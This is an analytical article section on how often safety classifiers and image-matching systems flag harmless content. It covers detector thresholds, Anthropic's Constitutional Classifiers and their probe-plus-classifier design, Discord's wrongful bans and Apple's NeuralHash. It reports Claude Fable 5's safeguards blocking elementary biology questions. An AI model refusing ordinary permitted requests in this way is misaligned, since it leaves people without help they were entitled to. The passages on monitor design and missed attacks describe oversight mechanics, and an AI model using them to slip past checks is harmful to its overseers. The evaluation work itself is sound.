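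Tehabsim and colleagues also set MTK's threshold from small samples of ToxicChat. MTK then flagged fewer harmless ToxicChat prompts than it did with the Dolly threshold. Because the ToxicChat samples were no larger than the Dolly sample, most of the extra false detections with the Dolly threshold must come from setting it on a different population of prompts.

Part of this change was specific to MTK, whose reference prompts include 300 from Dolly. Other Dolly prompts probably resemble these and get low scores, which lowers the threshold. But a much simpler detector with no reference prompts, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, also flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat prompts. Results were similar on WildChat, another collection of real conversations, where thresholds set on Dolly flagged more than 5% of prompts in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chatbot.

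Correcting the threshold greatly reduced recall. With the Dolly threshold, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve types on Llama-2, but only by flagging almost a quarter of harmless prompts from real users. With the threshold set from real prompts, it caught 57.0%, and with false detections limited to 1%, it caught only 12.5%. Its average AUROC was 0.935 in all three cases.

### Real traffic can differ too

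A threshold set on one sample of real prompts may not carry over to another. Karne set thresholds to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts, a sample large enough to estimate that rate to within about 20%. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which also contains real conversations. Among other differences, 46% of the WildChat prompts were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS prompts. Resetting the thresholds to flag 1% of the LMSYS prompts reduced recall. Of 344 harmful requests that a chatbot had answered, Qwen3Guard missed 245 with the WildChat threshold and 330 with the LMSYS one.

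A sample can also contain less variety than its size suggests. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a detector that flags an AI agent's replies if they closely resemble emails the agent has retrieved. Xiao set the threshold separately for two agents, using 192 harmless replies from each, and the detector flagged none of these replies. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate should then be below about 1.6%. On 192 new replies per agent, however, the detector flagged 15 (8%) from one and 69 (36%) from the other. The rule of three assumes independent replies from the same population, but each original set of 192 came from only 24 request templates, and the new replies used different templates and email formats.

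Traffic also changes over time. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), thresholds set on early weeks to give a 1% false-alarm rate raised alarms in 12% of later weeks without attacks.

A developer can look for this weakness before release by setting the threshold on one population and testing it on another. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such a test for detectors of cyber misuse. Both the validation data and the test data included harmless prompts likely to cause false alarms, but only those in the test data were about coding. This kind of test shows whether a threshold still works when the population changes in one particular way. A company has to measure live traffic, as Anthropic has done, to learn how often a classifier flags actual users.

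## Anthropic's classifiers measured on live conversations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published flag rates from its own traffic for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because their training data comes from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The list allows help with college chemistry homework, for example, but forbids help with making nerve agents.

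### 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier to check users' prompts and another to check Claude's answers. They randomly sampled 5,000 conversations from free and paying Claude.ai users and compared refusal rates with and without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

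That figure partly reflects a limit the team set. They chose the thresholds that blocked the most attacks in a test set while adding refusals to at most 0.5% of multi-turn conversations from WildChat. They also set looser limits of 5% on single prompts and on harmless requests that sound dangerous. With these thresholds, the guarded system refused more than 95% of attack prompts, compared with 14% for Claude alone.

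The paper reports no human labels for the 5,000 conversations, so calling the 19 extra refusals false detections assumes that none of those users wanted help with chemical weapons. That assumption is likely true but unchecked.

Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes the increase in refusals as not statistically significant. Its error bars are binomial intervals around each refusal rate, which suit a comparison of two separate samples. If Claude alone refused 2% of conversations, two separate samples of 5,000 could easily differ by half a percentage point by chance. But the team probably tested the same conversations with and without the classifiers, as it did in a separate test on chemistry questions. If so, the increase is real, because a classifier can only add refusals and must have caused all 19 extra ones. The size of the increase is still uncertain,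 with a Wilson interval of 0.24% to 0.59%.

The rate also depends on what the constitution forbids. The 0.38% comes from a version that covered only chemical weapons. A version covering the wider group of weapons refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. An early prototype, designed to prioritize robustness, refused about 44%.

### From 0.38% to 0.05%

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow deployment of a successor on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores real traffic without affecting users. The successor flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

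The paper doesn't give the number of queries, but the sampling error in the flag rate is probably small. Even one million queries would produce about 500 flags, enough to place the rate between 0.046% and 0.055%. A sample of 5,000 would have contained only two or three flags. The paper also doesn't report the final system's threshold on live traffic or any human review of the flagged queries.

The new rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.38%, although Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents it as an 87% drop and describes both figures as refusals of harmless queries. The 0.38% counts extra refusals per conversation under a chemical-weapons constitution, while the new rate counts flags per query under a broader one. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the first design and measured several versions on production traffic.

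| System | Production queries refused |
|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both using separate classifiers | 0.036% |
| Final system | 0.050% |

The final system refused 32% fewer queries than the rebuilt first design. Two intermediate versions refused even fewer, but the final system took less compute to run and was harder to get past. These versions guarded different Claude models, so differences in traffic may explain some of the gaps.

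Cunningham and colleagues set the first two systems in the table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and both refused a smaller share of production traffic. In Karne's tests, by contrast, thresholds set on WildChat flagged too many harmless prompts from another collection. A threshold can therefore flag more or less than intended when the traffic changes.

### Two stages and their false detections

The final system first screened every exchange with a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations Claude computes while it answers. The probe took almost no compute to run. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system refused an exchange if a weighted average of the two classifiers' logits was high enough.

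For every million queries, the probe escalated about 55,000 and the system refused about 500. Had the probe refused everything it escalated, there would have been 110 times as many refusals. The first stage can have a high false-positive rate because the second stage clears more than 99% of what it receives. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the two rates multiply:

5.5% escalated × 0.9% of those refused ≈ 0.05% refused overall

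The 0.9% applies only to exchanges that the probe had already flagged. A tester who ran the second classifier on randomly chosen harmless prompts would probably get a much lower rate, and multiplying that rate by 5.5% would make the whole system look better than it is.

The second stage helps most when the two classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than those of two separate classifiers did with each other. But they measured this on attempted attacks, so it doesn't show that the second classifier corrects the probe's mistakes on harmless chemistry questions. They also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55, so this could lead to some extra refusals of those requests.

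The system re-scores an answer as Claude writes it, so repeated checks can stop a long harmless answer, as happened with ResponseGuard. Cunningham and colleagues therefore smooth the probe's score over neighbouring tokens, so that one unusually high value is less likely to stop an answer.

### What a refusal rate establishes

A company can measure its refusal rate without labelling anything, and that rate is an upper limit on the false-positive rate. If a system flags 500 queries per million, at most 500 of them can be harmless. When misuse is rare, nearly all the flags must be false, so the false-positive rate is close to that limit.

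Precision is different. Suppose 10 queries per million are harmful. Even if the system catches all 10, only 10 of its 500 flags are correct, a precision of 2%. If it misses some of them, precision is lower. In general, with p for the refusal rate and π for prevalence:

precision ≤ π / p

The table shows what a refusal rate of 0.05% implies at different prevalences.

| Harmful queries per million | False-positive rate | Highest possible precision |
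|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0499% to 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.049% to 0.05% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.04% to 0.05% | 20% |
| 500 | 0 to 0.05% | 100% |

Anthropic's papers don't give the prevalence of weapons-related misuse, so precision could be anywhere in the range shown in the last column. Recall also can't be estimated from the refusal rate.

To measure precision, reviewers who know the policy would have to read a random sample of the flagged queries. If they read 300 and found 6 true detections, precision would be 2%, with a confidence interval of 0.9% to 4.3%. They could also check whether those 6 had higher scores than the other 294, although six is too few for a precise answer. Anthropic tests for misses separately, by paying people to attack the system.

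### How a low average can hide a high rate for one profession

Harmless chemistry questions are more likely than harmless questions about cooking or tax to resemble forbidden ones. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on three sets of chemistry questions.

| Test set | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations, for comparison | 0.38% |
| MMLU, chemistry exam questions | 1.50% |
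| WildChat, 1,000 user queries about chemistry | 3.4% |
| GPQA, graduate-level chemistry questions | 26.05% |

The first and third rows include only refusals that the classifiers added to Claude's own. Claude alone refused 3.6% of the WildChat chemistry queries.

The exam questions come from public tests of knowledge, so blocking one is almost certainly a false detection. Sharma and colleagues attribute the high GPQA rate to the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry. When the team held the classifiers' ability to stop attacks constant, larger classifiers generally had lower false-positive rates on both exams.

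These differences add up for someone who asks about chemistry regularly. At 3.4% per conversation, a person with 20 chemistry conversations a week has about a 50% chance of at least one block. At the average rate of 0.38%, the chance is 7%. (Both figures assume that blocks are independent. Someone who keeps returning to one sensitive subject may be blocked repeatedly, and others not at all.)

A classifier can often falsely flag queries from a small specialist group with little effect on its average rate. Suppose research chemists send 1,000 of every million queries and the classifier flags 26% of theirs, as on GPQA, or 260 queries. If it also flags 240 of the other 999,000 queries, the overall rate is 0.05%, but chemists are flagged about a thousand times as often as everyone else. A profession that sent one query in 2,000 could have every query blocked without pushing the average above 0.05%,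 provided no other queries were flagged. Testers have to sample the group separately to see this, as with identity groups in Perspective's data.

### Claude Fable 5 and biology

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with much broader classifiers, which covered most of biology as well as cybersecurity. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic warned at launch that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and put the average at under 5% of sessions.

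A session can contain many queries, so this rate per session isn't directly comparable with the earlier rate of 0.05% per query. If every session had 20 queries and flags were independent, flagging 5% of sessions would mean flagging about 0.26% of queries. Flags probably cluster in certain sessions, which would make the rate per query higher.

Press reports soon described elementary questions that triggered the switch. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI na świecie nie chce mówić o katarze* (2026), a Polish article about tests by The Verge, lists questions about mitochondria, hay fever, asthma drugs and how mRNA vaccines work, though Fable did answer questions about DNA and cancer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a switch, but the same question later got a normal answer.

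Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, told Mint that Fable wouldn't answer any query, not even "hello" (*Anthropic's new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*). Unutmaz suspected that a chat history full of biology was the cause. If so, one person's past work could cause a false detection on every new query while barely changing the average false detection rate across users.

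The government's export controls took Fable offline in June, and complaints resumed when it returned in July. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) quotes an in-product notice that called the safeguards "intentionally broad". Such reports show that the false detections happened, but not how often, because people rarely post screenshots of ordinary answers.

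Anthropic had expected many of these errors. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin", and the margin was larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose this because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

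This trade-off depends on precision. At 2%, a system blocks 49 harmless queries for each harmful one, so blocking is worthwhile only if one miss is at least 49 times as bad as one false detection. A company that fears a biological weapon would accept far more false detections for each harmful query blocked. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them also reduces the harm of each false detection, at least for people whose questions the weaker model can answer well.

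In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier, retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches in its tests. It didn't give the absolute rates before and after the change, and neither can be calculated from the June figure, which covers all topics.

The improvement was also uneven. Everyday health questions and schoolwork should now trigger far fewer switches, but Fable still passes requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, which is now Claude Opus 5. If, for example, 850 of every 1,000 switches had come from everyday questions and 150 from professional research, removing all of the first group would reduce switches by 85% but leave the number affecting researchers unchanged.

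The number of remaining switches that count as false detections depends on the policy. Anthropic's classifier is meant to flag "dual-use" requests, which could serve either medicine or weapons. A vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus is a true detection under that policy, even if the researcher's purpose is legitimate. Reviewers would need to label each flagged request for both whether it falls within the policy and whether it was harmful. The first label would measure the classifier's errors, and the second would show how much legitimate research the policy blocks.

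## Discord's image matching and the wrongful bans of 2026

Platforms that look for images of child sexual abuse often measure how similar each upload is to abuse images that people have already identified. In July 2026, Discord, a chat service, admitted that it had wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts after its matching system flagged harmless pictures, including some of chessboards.

### How a perceptual hash works

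The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) distinguishes cryptographic hashes, which find only exact copies of a file, from perceptual hashes, which also find altered copies, such as cropped or resized ones. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* follows the UK regulator Ofcom in describing how a perceptual hash is usually made. The software converts the image to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into squares and gives each square a value based on its brightness relative to its neighbours.

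A toy version could shrink every image to four rows of five squares. It would write 1 if a square is brighter than the one to its right and 0 if not, which makes four bits per row and 16 in all. A row with brightnesses of 200, 180, 190, 120 and 60 becomes 1011. Lightening the whole photo changes all five numbers but none of the comparisons, so the row is still 1011. A white logo that raises the last square from 60 to 130 changes one bit, giving 1010.

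| Image | Hash | Bits that differ from the known image |
|---|---|---|
| Known harmful image | 1011 0110 1101 0011 | 0 |
| Copy with a logo | 1010 0110 1101 0011 | 1 |
| Unrelated photo | 0110 1100 0111 1010 | 9 |

If the system flags images that differ in two bits or fewer, it catches the copy and passes the unrelated photo.

All the squares of a blank page are equally bright, so its hash is 16 zeros. A chessboard gets the same hash, because each of the 20 squares covers equal areas of black and white and becomes the same grey. A spreadsheet with hundreds of small cells also averages out to a nearly even grey. If the list contains one almost featureless image, such as a dark frame from a video, all three could match it at a distance of zero. A stricter threshold wouldn't prevent these matches, because exact copies also have a distance of zero.

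Real hashes are longer and better designed, but they too discard most of the detail. If PDQ's 256-bit hashes were random, two images would match at its threshold of 30 about once in 10³⁸ comparisons. False matches at that distance therefore almost always come from images that share some structure. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the most widely used tool. The Commission cites an estimate from testing that its false-positive rate is at most 1 in 50 billion, though any such estimate depends on the images the testers used.

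### Three faults

Discord explained the bans in a thread on X, which donn (2026), in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, quotes in full. By the company's account, about 8,200 accounts were affected between May and early July, and another 200 over one weekend. Three things went wrong:

| Stage | What Discord intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Flag images that resemble known harmful ones | The system also flagged harmless images |
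| During human review | Pause the account's uploads | The system banned the account |
| After a reviewer cleared the account | Lift the restriction | The ban stayed in place |

Only the first fault concerns the score. Discord said that staff review every flag because similarity matching can produce false positives. If the rest of the process had worked, a false match would only have paused the user's uploads for a short time. Discord blamed a single bug for both the bans and the failure to lift them, but a team would need separate tests to catch the two failures.

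One user reported a permanent suspension for child abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*). In *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026), Windows Central found it hard to imagine a reviewer deciding that a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban. Discord said no reviewer had made that decision and that staff had cleared the accounts. It also said it had unbanned everyone affected, but Windows Central noted that a community note on the company's post disputed this.

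Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, linked grid-like images only to the 200 weekend bans and said the other 8,000 or so involved "other benign images" (full statement in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, 2026). The weekend bans therefore probably shared a cause, but the earlier ones may have had many. Some headlines nevertheless blamed grids for all the bans.

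Discord wrongly banned about 1 in 24,000 of its more than 200 million monthly users. The company hasn't said how many flags were correct over the same period, so precision is unknown.

### Which system misfired

Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) describes two matching systems. One compares hashes, including PhotoDNA's, to find copies of known abuse images. The other uses a machine-learning model to find new abuse images that resemble known ones. The Commission identifies this model as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to associate images with text. A Discord executive told Semafor, in *How advances in AI can make content moderation harder — and easier*, that visual similarity to known images gives a baseline for what could plausibly be unknown abuse material.

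Discord's phrase "similarity matching" could describe either system, and the company hasn't said which one failed. donn blamed a "neural hash collision" in the title of a post but wrote in the text that Discord appears to use PhotoDNA. Another commenter on the same page suspected machine learning. In the Russian report *Discord стал ошибочно банить пользователей за скриншоты с сеткой или таблицей*, Championat guessed that people had used grids to disguise banned images and that the system had learned to treat any grid as a violation. All of these explanations are unconfirmed.

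The right repair depends on the cause. A perceptual hash may confuse grids because shrinking removes their detail, in which case the operator could skip images with too little detail to hash reliably. CLIP may place two grids close together because it recognises both as grids, and skipping low-detail images wouldn't fix that. The PhotoDNA database may also contain an error. Discord adds newly confirmed images to it, so one wrong verdict could make every similar harmless image match. Deleting that entry would then fix the problem.

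### Errors with a shared cause

A large test can miss this kind of fault. Suppose a matcher wrongly flags half of all grid images and nothing else, and grids make up 1 in 10,000 uploads. Its false-positive rate on the platform is then 50 per million. A tester runs it on a million holiday photographs, none of which shows a grid, and finds no false matches. By the rule of three, the rate should be below 3 per million. That bound is correct for holiday photographs, but the rate on the platform is more than 16 times as high.

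A random sample of the platform's own uploads would avoid the problem, because grids would appear in it as often as they do in traffic. But the result would apply only to the period sampled. If a new list entry or a software update introduced the fault in May, a sample from April would not reveal it.

Shared causes also make error counts harder to predict. If N errors occur independently, the standard deviation of the count is about √N. If they arrive in clusters of m, there are only N/m independent events, and the standard deviation is

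m × √(N/m) = √(mN)

When errors come in clusters of m, the standard deviation of their total is √m times as large as when they are independent. For 8,400 independent errors, the standard deviation is 92, so the 95% range is about 8,400 ± 180. If the errors came in 42 clusters of 200, the standard deviation would be about 1,300 and the range 8,400 ± 2,500. An analyst who assumed independence would report an interval 14 times too narrow. Clusters of unequal size would widen the true range further.

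The weekend that exposed the fault had about 100 wrongful bans a day, which was below the average for the period up to early July. That average was about 130 a day if the wrongful bans began on 1 May, and higher if they began later in May. The weekend probably drew attention because users could see what their images had in common.

### Reviewers' verdicts as a running test

Discord already had the labels it needed to find the fault, because its human reviewers had cleared thousands of accounts, each a confirmed false detection. Here is a made-up week of verdicts, sorted by distance, from a similar system that uses a 256-bit hash.

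| Distance | Matches reviewed | Cleared as harmless | Share cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |
| 11 to 20 | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| 21 to 30 | 150 | 105 | 70% |

False matches are much more common in the last band, so the distance helps distinguish them from true ones. Lowering the threshold from 30 to 20 would remove 105 of the 118 false matches but also lose 45 true ones. Suppose the log also records which list entry each image matched, and 90 of the false matches, but no true ones, involve the same entry. Deleting that entry would remove most of the false matches and keep every true one, even if the false matches had a distance of zero.

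An automatic alert could find such an entry within days. If an entry averages one false match a week, it would get ten or more in a week by chance about once in 9 million weeks. According to Discord, the main US database held more than 6.3 million hashes in 2023. Even if every hash averaged one false match a week, chance would trigger less than one alert a week across the whole list. Meta told the Commission that it has an alert system to make sure "high volume clusters" get reviewed.

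Discord could have detected the bug that kept cleared accounts banned without statistics, by comparing its lists of cleared and banned accounts each day. At 130 accounts a day, the comparison would probably have found accounts on both lists on the first day.

### Apple's one-in-a-trillion claim

Apple (2021) proposed using a perceptual hash called NeuralHash to check photos for known abuse images as users uploaded them to iCloud. Its staff would see low-resolution copies of the matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches, and would report the account only if they confirmed that the photos were abuse images. Apple later dropped the plan.

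Apple's tests produced three false matches among 100 million photographs that were not abuse images. If the errors were independent, the exact 95% interval is 0.6 to 8.8 per 100 million. A separate test on about 500,000 images of adult pornography produced no false matches. Apple assumed a much higher false-match rate of 1 in a million and claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below 1 in a trillion.

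Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains how the threshold of 30 follows from that assumption and a library larger than any real user's. With N photos and an error rate of p, the average number of false matches is λ = Np. If errors are independent and λ is small, the chance of at least t false matches is close to

λᵗ / t!

For a library of 10,000 harmless photos, λ is 0.01.

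| Matches required | Chance of wrongly flagging the account |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 6 million |
| 5 | 1 in 1.2 trillion |

Five matches would be enough for this library. With a threshold of 30, the chance stays below one in a trillion for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photos, though calculating it for libraries that large requires the full Poisson formula.

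The figures in the table depend on false matches being independent of each other. Suppose that one account in 100 contains a set of 30 nearly identical pictures, such as screenshots of a chess game, and that if one picture in a set matches, they all do. Each picture still has a 1 in a million chance of a false match, but the chance that a set pushes its owner's account over the threshold is also 1 in a million. The system would therefore wrongly flag at least one account in 100 million, which is 10,000 times the claimed limit. Requiring 30 matches instead of one does not protect the owners of these sets.

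Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, objected that nothing was known about Apple's main set of test photos and that NeuralHash may not treat all kinds of images alike. The smaller test doesn't resolve this objection, because by the rule of three, no false matches in 500,000 images is compatible with a rate of up to 6 per million, six times the worst case Apple assumed. To guard against errors in the hash list itself, Apple planned to use only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in separate jurisdictions, so one organisation's mistake couldn't have caused matches.

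### Error figures from the European Union

The Commission's report contains the latest official compilation of error figures for scanning in the EU. It covers the five companies that submitted data for 2023 and 2024, and Discord is not one of them.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Share of hash matches that reviewers did not confirm |
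| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Share of items acted on that Meta restored after appeals |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Share of appeals that led to a reversal |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Share of cases flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |
| Microsoft | – | – | Too little data, according to the company |

These figures aren't comparable enough to rank the companies. Google's is the closest to a direct measure of false detections, because people checked the flagged items. Its error rate halved, but with so few errors, a change this large would occur by chance about 1 time in 18, even if the errors were independent. Meta's figure counts only successful appeals. Users appealed about 5% of Meta's actions in 2024 and won 2.3% of those appeals. If wrongly flagged users were more likely to appeal than others, the true error rate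 was between 0.12% and 2.3%. LinkedIn's zero is 0 divided by 0, so it doesn't measure an error rate. Yubo, a social app, looks for new abuse images and grooming, which is harder than matching known images.

Microsoft scanned about 21 billion items worldwide in the two years. If PhotoDNA's estimated false-match rate of 1 in 50 billion applied to each item, the expected number of false matches would be less than one. Microsoft reported reversing decisions on 34 items. The Commission's report doesn't give the reasons, so the errors may have come from other tools or from staff.

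The report also wrongly equates a precision of 99% with a false-positive rate of 0.1% when it describes a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation. Both figures can be true only if at least 9% of the images are abuse material. Microsoft identified abuse material in 0.00027% of the items it scanned. At that prevalence, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would give a precision of at most 0.3%.

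The privacy campaigner Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, argues that the real error rate is 50% to 75%, citing German police and a former EU commissioner. That range may include images that break a platform's rules but not national law. Sweden, for example, told the Commission that some of the reports it receives don't concern crimes under Swedish law. Breyer also infers that the tools must be less accurate than the table suggests, because its figures leave out human review. But the Commission excluded it so that the figures would describe the technology alone, and review would reduce the errors.

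The EU rules that allowed this scanning expired on 3 April 2026. The Council adopted a replacement on 24 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted Regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation for child sexual abuse detection* (2026), and it will apply until 3 April 2028. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), companies should publish the numbers and ratios of errors for the technologies they use within six months of the regulation entering into force, and then every January. A cluster of errors could still be hard to detect in a yearly ratio, since at Meta's 2024 volume, another 200 false matches over one weekend would have raised the ratio by only about 0.01 percentage points.
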